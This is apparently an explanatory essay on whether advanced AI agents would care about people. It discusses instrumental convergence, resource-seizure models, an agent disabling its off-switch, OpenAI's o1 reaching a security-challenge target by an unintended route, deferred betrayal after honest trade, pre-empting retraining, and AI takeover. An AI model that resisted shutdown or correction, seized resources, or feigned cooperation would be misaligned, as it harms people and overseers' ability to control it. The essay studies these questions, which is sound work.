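AlphaZero's success shows that a machine can become superhuman at a closed game without human data, but it is much weaker evidence about what goals a machine will have. AlphaGo learned from human games and AlphaGo Zero didn't. This affected how well they played, but both played to win at Go because DeepMind rewarded both for winning. The comparison also suggests that adding human data isn't enough to make a machine's goal about people.

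Chess and Go are also unusually easy for a program to learn alone. The rules are exact, a program can play millions of games with little computation, and everyone agrees on who won. Schmidhuber told The Hindu that board games are "kind of simple" because a program can choose its move without having to learn from a sequence of past events. An agent that runs someone's business has none of these advantages. It can't learn whether a customer will forgive a late delivery by playing against itself, and its success depends partly on what people want, which they may not have decided yet.

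Schmidhuber also treats skills and values differently. He says babies learn rather little from their parents and a lot from their own experiments. But when The Hindu asked whether AI could learn ethics, he said people can in principle teach an AI anything they can teach by demonstration. He gave the example of parents who punish a child for burning ants with a lens, and the child gradually adopts their values. On this account, an agent could learn physics by itself and still learn from people how to treat them.

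### What a trained agent might want

Companies build current AI agents by training models on enormous amounts of human writing and then on tasks. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) lists the goals that such an agent might end up with. It accompanies AI 2027, a group of forecasters' scenario for the near future of AI, and concerns an imaginary model called Agent-3. Agent-3's training consists largely of video games, mathematics, coding and computer use, and other programs do almost all the grading. About 95% of its developer's research effort goes into making it better at these tasks. Written rules for its behavior matter for only a small portion of them.

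Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated how likely each kind of goal is to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. Several kinds could do so at once, so the estimates add up to more than 100%. The second column shows whether each kind would be about people.

| Candidate goal | About people? | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the written rules specify | Yes, if the rules are about helping people or being honest with them | 25% | 5% | 40% |
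| What the developers intended | Yes, at least about the developers' wishes | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | Usually, but perhaps in a harmful way | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or a high score | Only if it wants the approval of human graders | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies for reward, or generally useful things such as knowledge and resources | Depends on what was in the training | 50% | 80% | 50% |
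| Something else | Could be either | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The argument for reward as the goal is that an agent with any other goal will sometimes score lower in training than one that cares only about its score, and training will then push it toward caring about the score. Kokotajlo's main counterexample is that reward also shapes people, yet few are obsessed with it the way a heroin addict is. Larsen's and Kokotajlo's estimates for this goal differ by a factor of ten, so they are best read as rough guesses. For Agent-3, reward would mostly be a machine-only goal, because the graders are machines.

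A proxy is something that correlated with reward during training. In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in a maze and always put the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. Kokotajlo imagines that Agent-3, after playing thousands of video games, might similarly come to want scores to go up, so that a shiny score counter in its office chat would distract it from its work. He also suggests that it might come to value learning for its own sake and dislike repetition, because both traits are useful in many tasks. This would give it something like Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity without anyone having designed it.

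Proxies can also be about people. Kokotajlo points out that humans came to value honesty and a good reputation among their peers because these tended to go along with reward. But humans grow up around other people, whereas Agent-3 spends most of its training with code and games. An agent whose reward depended on long dealings with the same customers might be more likely to acquire goals about them. Experiments could partly answer how further training on tasks affects an agent's existing regard for people.

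All three forecasters also give at least an 80% chance that an agent would have a mixture of goals, pursuing one in some situations and a different one in others. Kokotajlo compares this to someone who believes he works for the good of humanity but in practice thinks only about his career, until he sees a child drowning in a pond and makes a large sacrifice to help. An AI agent like this might care about the person it was talking to, then spend a week on a programming job in which nothing reminded it of people.

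## Whether an agent with machine-only goals would leave people alone

Schmidhuber expects machines with machine-only goals to leave people alone, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to use up the Earth. Who is right depends on how much such machines would need and whether they would spare what people need.

### Why different goals call for the same means

In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI system would try to stay in operation, keep its goals unchanged and gather resources, unless its designers specifically prevented this. Bostrom refined the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which lists five such aims: survival, keeping the same final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. A machine that only wants to calculate more digits of pi has a reason to avoid being destroyed or given a new goal, even though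 it doesn't value survival for its own sake, because either would stop its calculations.

Even an agent with modest interests could use a lot of resources. Bostrom considers one that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could use matter and energy from other star systems to defend the planet or to build computers that plan how to run it better. By the same reasoning, an agent that cares only about something far away could find a use for the Earth. Bostrom adds in a footnote that people might be a threat to such an agent and are certainly a physical resource. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might turn the whole Earth into computers to help.

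The strength of the thesis depends on what "almost any" means. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* counts a means as convergent if an agent with randomly generated final goals would more likely than not pursue it. This is a reasonable way to represent ignorance about an agent's goals, but developers don't pick goals at random. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that even random goals would only bias an agent toward certain choices, not guarantee them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites his objection and replies that the case for survival as a convergent means holds regardless. If a goal takes time to achieve, switching the agent off too early makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. This seems right, but it applies only until the agent has finished, and it doesn't show that the agent would want more resources than it has.

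### A world divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, try to prove the part about resources. They divide the world into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions use up resources and others produce them, and the agent can spend what it gets from one region in any other. It gives each region a score that depends only on that region's final state, adds up the scores, and carries out the plan with the highest total:

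U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if its score there is the same whatever sᵢ is. In this model, an agent with machine-only goals is indifferent to the region where people live.

In the paper's toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its score is the number of 1s in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares only about its own region, which has four bits that are all 0, and the people's region also has four bits. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it can score at most 2, by burning two of its own bits and using the energy to flip the other two. If it burns the people's four bits, it can flip all four of its own and score 4. It burns their bits because this doubles its score,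 and it would do the same if nobody lived there.

The general result requires that the agent can get more resources from the people's region than it uses to get them, as with solar panels that produce more energy than it took to make them. The extra resources must also let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them. When both conditions hold, every optimal plan extracts something from the people's region, whether by trade or by force. If the extra resources are useless elsewhere, taking them doesn't change the agent's score, so it could either take them or leave them.

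Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend the result to an agent that cares a little about the people's region. It will still take resources from there if it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose in that region. In the four-bit example, the agent scores 4 points if it burns the bits and 2 if it doesn't. If it also awarded itself 1 point for leaving the people's region exactly as it was, it would still burn the bits, since leaving them would bring only 3 points, but with an award of 3 points it would leave them alone, since that would bring 5.

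But an agent can care what happens in a region without caring what the people there want. If the agent in the toy example also values 1s in the people's region, it will turn bits there into 1s and burn nearly all the others. People who wanted some other pattern would lose it either way.

### What the result assumes

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who found Omohundro's argument obvious. The proofs are short, and the assumptions already contain most of the conclusions.

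The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model always prefers a higher score, however small the improvement. It also acts in every region at once and knows what each action will do, so it never has to decide whether a region is worth its attention. A real agent might never act in a region that offered it little. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model doesn't show when an agent with limited abilities would start behaving this way, but they think it indicates what such an agent would do if it could work out how.

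The people in the model don't act. Their region responds to the agent's actions according to fixed rules, so the model can represent their resistance only as resources the agent uses up. If they could make the agent use more resources taking theirs than it would gain, the theorem wouldn't apply. People also can't switch the agent off unless the model includes a special rule for it, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider a crude fix.

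The theorem also doesn't establish how much the agent takes. It would hold even if the agent only put a single solar panel in a desert. The agent in the toy example strips the people's region almost bare because the last bit is as easy to burn as the first and just as useful, but on Earth some resources are much harder to get than others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that living matter holds about another 10⁸ joules per square metre. Burning all living matter would therefore yield, once, about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. They still find it implausible that a superintelligent machine would not think this energy worth collecting, given how much people already extract from the biosphere.

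### A cheaper source of puzzles

Schmidhuber's curious agent, which earns reward by finding shorter descriptions of what it has observed, might seem to be an exception. It might want to keep people around because they produce science and art.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that this agent could get what it wants more efficiently from devices it builds than from people. Each device would use a short secret number, called a seed, to generate a long sequence that looks random, and would later reveal the seed. Suppose a 100-bit seed generates a million bits. Until the device reveals the seed, the agent needs about a million bits to store the sequence. Afterwards it needs only the seed and the short program that expands it, so it earns a reward of nearly a million, compared with 610 for studying a whole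 town in the earlier example. The agent can then build another device.

Yudkowsky made this objection to Schmidhuber in person, after a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. It applies to any reward that counts all improvements in compression equally. A designer could refuse to reward the agent for sequences it generates itself, but the agent might then get another machine to generate them. Schmidhuber now expects AIs to lose interest in people eventually, so the objection matters most for what they do after that. An agent that can always get more reward by building one more device will always have a use for more material and power, as the agent in the regions model does.

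Yudkowsky and Soares think people overlook such solutions because they imagine what a *human* who loved simple explanations would do. They describe an experiment from the late 1970s in which the biologist Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles for slow population growth. Some of the beetles became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some ate larvae, though one might have hoped they would eat moderately.

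### Earth's share of the sunlight

In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares describes a machine freezing the Earth. A machine could do this by surrounding the Sun with a shell of solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. It could spare people by leaving a gap in the shell, and the energy it would lose by doing so is easy to calculate.

Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with an area of πR², where R is the Earth's radius, about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere with an area of 4πd², where d is the distance to the Earth, about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. The Earth's share is therefore

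πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² = (4.1 × 10¹³) / (9 × 10²²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Yudkowsky disagrees with people who are sure that a superintelligent machine would leave Earth its tiny share of the Sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where he works, he compares the machine to Bernard Arnault, a businessman with a fortune of about $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. If he bought random things at $77 each, he would run out of money before he had bought three billion of them, and there are far more than three billion things he could buy. An indifferent machine would likewise do slightly better by taking Earth's sunlight too, and would have no reason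 to leave it.

Yudkowsky is arguing only against the idea that the size of the solar system is enough to keep people safe. If a machine did care about people, they would be safe in a much smaller solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is only about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. (Growing their food takes considerably more.)

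Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agrees that an AI would give up very little by sparing people, but he draws a different conclusion. In a reply to Soares, he guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. He argues that even a very weak preference about people would therefore decide whether the AI killed them, so the important question is whether it would have one. Humanity would spend more than a trillionth of its resources, or about $100 a year, on many things, including the environment and gods that most people don't believe in. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways they could include some slight concern for the civilization that built it.

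The regions model leads to the same conclusion. If an agent's score is proportional to its resources, taking the Earth's sunlight raises the score by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An agent that valued leaving people as they are more than this gain would let the sunlight reach Earth.

Soares replied that an AI is, in his view, moderately likely to care slightly about something *like* humans, but that it might then replace people with a version it liked better. He and Yudkowsky develop this reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to their book. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish, including somebody's wish that humanity be destroyed. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, since they are the most numerous animals. Its other preferences could also interfere with its care for people,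 just as conservationists might get rid of mosquitoes that kill children.

These examples show that slight concern could go wrong in many ways, but most involve an AI that tries to improve people's lives. Leaving a gap in a shell of solar collectors is much simpler. A weak preference for not disturbing whoever is already there would be enough, so long as the AI had no stronger wish to change them. Nobody has shown how often training would produce such a preference, and Christiano himself puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

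Soares is mostly thinking of other causes of death. If several AIs were at war, one that expanded a few days sooner might win, and a slight concern for people might not justify the delay. A weak AI might kill people because it couldn't otherwise stop them from interfering. Or an AI might have a particular use for the Earth, such as turning it into a data centre. Soares doubts that there would be long fights over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

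### Goals with limits

An agent that didn't care about people might still leave them alone if its goal required very few resources. For example, a theorem-prover whose goal was to prove one theorem would need far less electricity than one whose goal was to prove as many as possible.

Bostrom doubts that limiting the quantity is enough. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had really made 32. Each check makes success slightly more certain, so the agent has no reason to stop unless its goal also penalizes something that checking uses, such as electricity. A designer could add such a penalty, or could have the agent accept any plan that is good enough, an idea that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon in 1956. Yudkowsky objects, as do Benson-Tilsen and Soares, that a good-enough plan might be to build a second agent without limits.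 That is possible, but an agent with low standards need not choose such an elaborate plan when a simple one would do.

Because people might switch an agent off before it finishes, they would be safer with one that had a short deadline or modest standards than with one that merely wanted a small number of things. Suppose that the theorem takes ten days to prove, and that each day there is a 1% chance that people will switch the agent off. Its chance of finishing is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If it could disable the switch with only a 2% chance of being caught and shut down, its chance of finishing would rise to 98%. An agent that wanted the highest possible chance of success would disable the switch, even though it wanted only one theorem. An agent that was satisfied with 90% wouldn't need to. Nor would an agent with an hour's work to do, since its risk of being switched off would be only about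 0.04%.

Companies may not want agents that leave people alone. Yudkowsky says that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Even if agents with limited goals behaved well for years, people would still have to deal with agents whose goals were not limited.

### Goals about how to do something

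An agent might want to solve mathematical problems by thinking about them, rather than by any means available, just as a person who enjoys crosswords doesn't want to copy the solution from tomorrow's newspaper. Seizing a power station wouldn't count as thinking, so Minsky's scenario wouldn't follow from that goal.

Developers might even produce this goal without trying. Suppose they reward an agent for each proof it finds, but it always works on one computer and never has a chance to get another. Its training fits both goals equally well, because it has never been in a situation where they would lead to different actions. Training it in such situations would help separate the two goals, but the agent could learn either one.

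Yudkowsky cites OpenAI's 2024 test of its o1 model on a computer security challenge. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text, but a fault in the test prevented the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a badly configured service that could start programs, and used it to launch a new copy of the program that printed the text. OpenAI had trained o1 by rewarding reasoning that reached correct answers, and Yudkowsky argues that this naturally produces persistence. The case shows that the model reached its target by a route its testers hadn't intended. It is weaker evidence that the model wanted resources for their own sake or for later use, since it only completed the task.

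An agent with a goal about thinking may be safe to switch off, depending on how it uses the goal. If it tries to think as much as possible, it has a reason to resist being switched off and to acquire more computers. If it will only ever act by thinking on its assigned computer, it won't disable the switch, because that would require some other kind of action. This second kind of agent might leave people alone even if it had no concern for them. The regions model can't represent it, because the model's scores depend only on how things end up.

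### Resources elsewhere

The physicist Frank Tipler argues that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that it may be easier to cool computers in space or to collect sunlight in the asteroid belt, but they argue that a machine could do this and use the Earth too, unless taking the Earth's resources would use up more than it gained. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* with a comparison to chimpanzees. Humans have plenty of other land, but they still destroy chimpanzee habitat because they can use that land too.

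A machine that left the Earth to look for energy might still use something that people need. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of the Earth, so the machine would find most of the nearby energy supply there.

An agent that starts on Earth needs chips, factories and rockets before it can establish itself in space, and it would have to buy, build or take them in places where people live. During this time people can still switch it off. Once it is established in space it no longer has to worry about that, but Soares argues that it would still have a reason to kill people, because they might build a rival superintelligence. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Christiano replies that a powerful AI could protect itself from people using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

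If Christiano is right, an AI that controlled most of the solar system could remove the threat from people without killing anyone, and even a slight concern for them would be enough to make it do so. An agent with a single data centre might have to give up much of what it had to get the same protection, and that slight concern might not be enough to make it do so.

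## Whether cooperation still pays when one side is far stronger

An AI agent that didn't care about people at all might still spare them because it gained from dealing with them. According to the social contract argument, it has a reason to spare them because people and AI agents could each hurt the other by breaking the rules. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume considered what would happen if only one side could hurt the other.

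### Hume's weaker creatures

Hume imagined creatures who live among us and can reason, but who are so weak in body and mind that they can't resist us or ever make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently out of humanity, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing, because they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them.

This follows from Hume's view that rules of justice exist because they are useful. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would bother with property, and after a shipwreck people grab whatever might save them. Rules between the strong and the helpless would also be useless, because the strong would give something up and get nothing back. Hume wrote that society "supposes a degree of equality". *Hume on Resentment* points out that Hume's creatures can obey orders, hand over their possessions and resent their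 position, but have no part in the conventions that create rights.

The argument for cooperation assumes that the victim can retaliate, which it cannot do in Hume's example. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who cheats loses later gains because the partner stops cooperating. If the partner is too weak to stop, the cheat gets 5 in every round instead of 3, so caring about future rounds no longer gives it a reason to cooperate.

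Hume thought this was plainly our situation with animals. He said Europeans were so much more powerful than the peoples they conquered that they imagined themselves in the same position, and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". They denied the conquered even the gentle treatment that Hume thought humanity required. His other example is more hopeful. In many nations men had reduced women to something like slavery and were collectively strong enough to keep them there, but Hume says women could usually break up the men's alliance by winning men over. People might likewise do better against several AI agents than against one, if some of the agents gained from siding with people.

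### What a weak party can still sell

A party with no power may still have something to offer. According to the theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI with a workshop full of robots can make 100 tables or 100 chairs an hour, while a person with hand tools can make 1 table or 2 chairs. The AI makes chairs fifty times as fast, but it gives up one table for every chair it makes, while the person gives up only half a table.

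Over two hours, she could make 4 chairs and exchange them for 3 of the AI's tables.

| Result of two hours' work | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 tables | 3 tables |
| AI | 196 tables and 4 chairs | 197 tables and 4 chairs |

Each ends up with one more table. The argument depends on the AI's time being limited, so that making a chair means not making something else. More copies of the AI would help it only if it had the chips, robots and electricity to run them.

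Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee the person a minimum income. The AI will never give more than one table for a chair, since it can make a chair itself by giving up one table. She can therefore earn at most 2 tables an hour, or 20 in a ten-hour day. Suppose the land and electricity that produce her food for a day would let the AI make 30 more tables. The AI can then outbid her for those resources, and she starves even though every trade she made left her better off than she would have been without it. If the AI learned to make twice as much of both goods from the same time and materials, the land and electricity would be worth 60 tables to it, but she could still earn at most 20.

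Someone who owned land would be much safer, because she could rent it out. In a world like this, people would live on what they owned instead of on their work. But Hume argues that the weak own things only while the strong allow it.

The trade also has to save the AI more time than it takes to arrange. In the furniture example, the whole gain from two hours of the person's work is 2 tables, which the AI can make in 72 seconds. If ordering, inspecting and collecting her chairs takes the AI longer than that, it will make its own chairs.

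### Why people don't trade with ants

In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) of the research group AI Impacts disputes the common argument that advanced AI wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. She argues that this misunderstands ants, which could clean pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, keep pests off crops, and carry glue into small cracks. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar. Grace guesses that $5 would be enough to hire them, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. She estimates that a colony of meat ants stripping a carcass moves about 70 grams a day, probably more than the weight of the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor.

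We couldn't get these services from ants by force, because attacking a colony would only leave us with dead ants and dirt. Grace thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it, and because an ant may not remember a promise for five minutes. Even a simple deal, such as putting a plate of honey in the garden if the ants all left the house, would benefit both sides. AI systems can talk to people, so an inability to communicate wouldn't prevent trade between them.

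Some readers objected that ants can't communicate because they can't think flexibly enough. They argued that an animal as clever as a dog could learn many of the jobs ants might do for us, and that humans might fall short of a superintelligent AI's requirements as ants fall short of ours. Grace answers that a useful trade needs very few shared ideas. People can understand an offer of electricity in return for work, even if they can't understand what the AI wants the work for.

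Dogs raise a different problem for her argument. Communication makes trade possible, but it also makes it easier for the stronger side to give orders. We communicate quite well with dogs, but instead of bargaining with them we bred them to do what we want. Some monkeys in Bali do better by stealing tourists' belongings and returning them for food, but they can bargain only because they can steal.

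Grace concedes that ants can do many things humans can't, whereas AI systems will probably one day do everything humans do. People would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. But she thinks AI might reach that point long after it becomes very powerful, and that people could have niche uses in the meantime. Even someone with no useful skills can save an AI some effort by moving out of its way, though an offer not to kill people if they move is as much a threat as a trade.

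### Trade or seizure

Comparative advantage shows that an AI can do better by trading with people than by ignoring them, but not that trading is better than taking what they have. In the furniture example, the AI can gain at most 10 tables from a full day of the person's work, even if it pays her as little as she would accept. It would gain 30 by taking the land that feeds her.

Whether taking it is worthwhile depends on the cost of conflict. Suppose, with purely illustrative figures, that trade with people is worth 2 to an AI in every period, and that after seizing their resources it would get 5 in every period. It gives each period 0.9 times the weight of the one before. Trade is then worth

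2 + 2(0.9) + 2(0.9)² + … = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20,

and seizure is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, less whatever the AI loses in the conflict.

| Cost of conflict | Value of trade | Value of seizure | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 40 | Seizure |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| 35 | 20 | 15 | Trade |

Patience makes conflict more attractive to the AI here, although it supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the AI bears the losses from conflict once and keeps what it takes. If it weights each period at 0.95 times the one before, instead of 0.9, trade is worth 40 and seizure is worth 100 before subtracting those losses, so starting a conflict is worthwhile even if the losses are 35.

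The result is very different if seizure destroys most of what people can offer. An AI that wanted people's skills or knowledge might get only 1 per period after a war, and would then prefer trade even if it could win the war without losing anything. Grace's point about force matters most in this case. People are safer the more an AI wants what they can do rather than what they own, because land, chips and power stations remain useful after their owners are gone.

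The AI's losses from a war can also change over time. Suppose it would lose 35 by fighting today but only 10 after ten periods, because it will have built its own power stations by then. Attacking now is worth 15 and trading forever is worth 20, but trading for ten periods and then attacking is worth about 27. The AI would trade honestly for those ten periods, and nothing in its conduct would show that it planned to stop.

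### Giving AI systems property

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose changing the law so that peace would be worth more to both people and AI systems. They are concerned with AI systems whose goals differ from those people want them to have. An AI system is currently its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to disempower people before they delete or retrain it.

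Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

A promise not to attack wouldn't solve the problem, because after a successful attack there might be no courts left to enforce it. A legal right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably help either. It would require people to keep systems they would rather delete, so an AI would doubt that they would respect the right for long. The AI would also expect people to worry about it becoming stronger and to attack it while they still could.

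Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems some of the rights that corporations have: to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, which it could use for its own goals. A court could enforce an agreement of this size. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got from a surprise attack. Property would also give an AI something to lose. Fines can't deter a system that expects its owner to delete it anyway, but they might deter one with savings. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems probably don't need political rights, whereas Chai and Railton want AI agents to take part in decisions that affect them.

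The figure of 1,667 exchanges assumes that a gain in the distant future counts as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. With these payoffs, that is true only if the agent discounts very little from one exchange to the next. If it values each exchange at 0.9 times the one before, an endless series of 3s is worth 30, far less than 5,000. The multiplier would have to be above 0.9994. Frequent exchanges make this easier to satisfy. An agent that traded once a day would just meet the threshold if it gave next year about 80% of the weight of this year, and one with thousands of contracts running at once could care much less about the future and still prefer peace. The proposal is therefore more convincing for AIs that trade heavily with people than for those that trade with them occasionally.

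Even if trade is worth more than a surprise attack, each side has to trust the other. A side that expects an attack does better to attack too, since it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side. If a side thinks the other will keep the peace with probability *p*, it expects 6,000*p* from trading and 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) from attacking, so it will trade only if *p* is at least 50%. If trade is worth 10,000, about 17% is enough. The rights would make peace possible but not certain, and they would work better the more valuable the trade was.

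Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today, and in a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither side could wipe out the other without large losses of its own. Another of their examples is closer to Hume's. The Portuguese Inquisition singled out rich Jewish merchants because it could take their wealth, which it then used to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal, but the Inquisition got the money while the whole country bore the loss. An AI that seized people's property might similarly leave other AIs to bear most of the loss from reduced trade. A model that treats all AIs as one player leaves out this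 possibility.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of "moderate power", which people can't reliably control but which would run a real risk by attacking. An AI strong enough to be sure of winning might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. They also say the plan would fail in the long run if human labour became worthless to AIs, since trade in resources alone would end once each resource had gone to whoever valued it most. They think comparative advantage could keep human labour valuable long after AIs surpass people at every task. They may be right, but peace would last only if that labour were worth more to the AI than what it could take.

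Another risk is that AI systems would use their earnings to become stronger. Salib and Goldstein reply that where the rights have any effect, the effect should be good on average. But if an AI spends its earnings on power stations and defences, a war may harm it less later than it would today, as in the example where the AI traded for ten periods before attacking. Lawmakers could limit what AI systems may own, though a stricter limit would also give them less to lose in a war.

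### What serving the weak would involve

If trade stopped being worthwhile, people would depend on what Hume called the compassion and kindness of the strong. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers how well things might go even if the stronger side were devoted to serving the weaker. He imagines that ants have got humans to do what ants want, and tells the story through seven short memoirs by the humans. He assumes that such loyalty can be built, and takes no position on whether an AI ought to be free instead.

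In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They do only what ants can understand, so they never develop science, and when a disease destroys the colonies they don't know what to do. In the second, the humans are free to act as they like and enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed huge numbers of them, release them next to the colonies and spear them, usually in time to protect the colonies. The ants couldn't have foreseen this and wouldn't understand it even if someone explained it.

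The next three memoirs describe attempts to get the benefits of human knowledge without the anteater farms. In the first, humans keep to their old tasks and study disease in their spare time. They identify the fungus that is killing the ants but do nothing about it. In the second, humans can only give information. They manage to tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection. In the third, humans may take only actions that ants would recognize. They lead sick ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies still collapse.

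The last two give humans much more freedom. In one, the ant hill is sacred and everything else is open to change, so humans spread through the galaxy to protect ants that never leave Earth. In the other, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and engineers accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what an ant would want if it understood physics, since an ant that understood the choice would no longer be much like an ant.

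People have an advantage over the ants in these stories because they can ask for an outcome without understanding how to achieve it. A patient who knows nothing about fungi can ask a doctor for a cure and say afterwards whether she feels better. This would help with the disease, but not with an AI that had secretly caused the disease in order to cure it, which is the equivalent of the anteater farms. Conitzer also considers whether people, unlike ants, could eventually understand anything important with enough time and help, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of this.

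In four of Conitzer's seven memoirs, the humans do what they are asked, but disease still kills many ants. An AI that cared about people would therefore need to find out what was good for them beyond what they thought to ask for. It could learn some of this from human writing and from dealing with people, if learning this way also left it caring about people's good.

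## Whether learning from people gives an agent goals about people

An AI that wanted to know what was good for people would have to learn it from them, by reading what they write, watching what they choose, or seeing how they react to what it does. Children learn in similar ways, and most grow up caring about at least some other people. But a learner can pick up a habit, a fact or a goal from someone else without picking up the other two.

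### Four ways of learning from other people

Suppose a girl learns to cook from her grandfather. She might copy him, stirring the soup the way he does without knowing why. She might infer what he wants when he stretches toward a jar he can't reach. He might tell her to salt the water and explain why. She might also learn from his approval and disapproval, when he smiles at her for sharing her food or frowns at her for wasting it.

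Any of these could give the girl a new goal, such as wanting her grandfather to enjoy his dinner. But she could also learn exactly how he likes his soup because he is judging a competition she wants to win.

*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) lists the ways children learn as a guide to designing AI agents that ordinary people could teach. Of these, internalization, an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, comes closest to taking over someone else's goal. Parents first talk a child through a task, keeping her attention on it and breaking it into steps. Later she talks herself through it aloud, and eventually she does so silently and judges her own work as her parents would. Sigaud and colleagues checked five kinds of AI agent for this ability and found it in only one. Even a child who has it may have internalized only her parents' advice, so that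 she checks her shoelaces by their standards but not for their sake.

### What children bring to the lesson

The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks human learners are unusual because they can share intentions. When two children build a tower together, each wants the two of them to build it, and each keeps track of the other's part as well as their own. *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) draws on this research. A two-year-old solves problems alone about as well as a chimpanzee of the same age. But two-year-olds also join in tasks where each person has a role, and share what they earn without prompting, which even adult chimpanzees don't do.

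In a 2006 experiment, Felix Warneken and Tomasello tested whether 24 children aged 18 months would help an adult who was having trouble. For example, he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it, or walked into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full of magazines. He offered no reward or thanks. Twenty-two of the children helped at least once, usually within ten seconds, before he had looked at them or mentioned the problem. They helped less in a comparison condition where he threw the marker down on purpose and didn't seem to want it back, so they were responding to his goal and not just picking things up.

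In a later study by the same two researchers, 20-month-olds who got a toy for helping went on to help less often than those who got nothing. This is hard to explain if children help mainly for what they get in return.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts more weight on copying. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes people who remove the cyanide from bitter cassava through a long series of steps that no one person could have worked out. They follow the steps because their elders do. He argues that learning from others changes what people want as well as what they do. Young children dislike the burn of chilli peppers, but in many places they come to enjoy it because the people around them do.

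Henrich's chilli example is good evidence that social learning can create a final goal, but that goal isn't about people. The toddlers are better evidence for concern about people, but they had received very little moral teaching by 18 months, so their willingness to help may predate social learning rather than result from it.

### What each kind of AI training rewards

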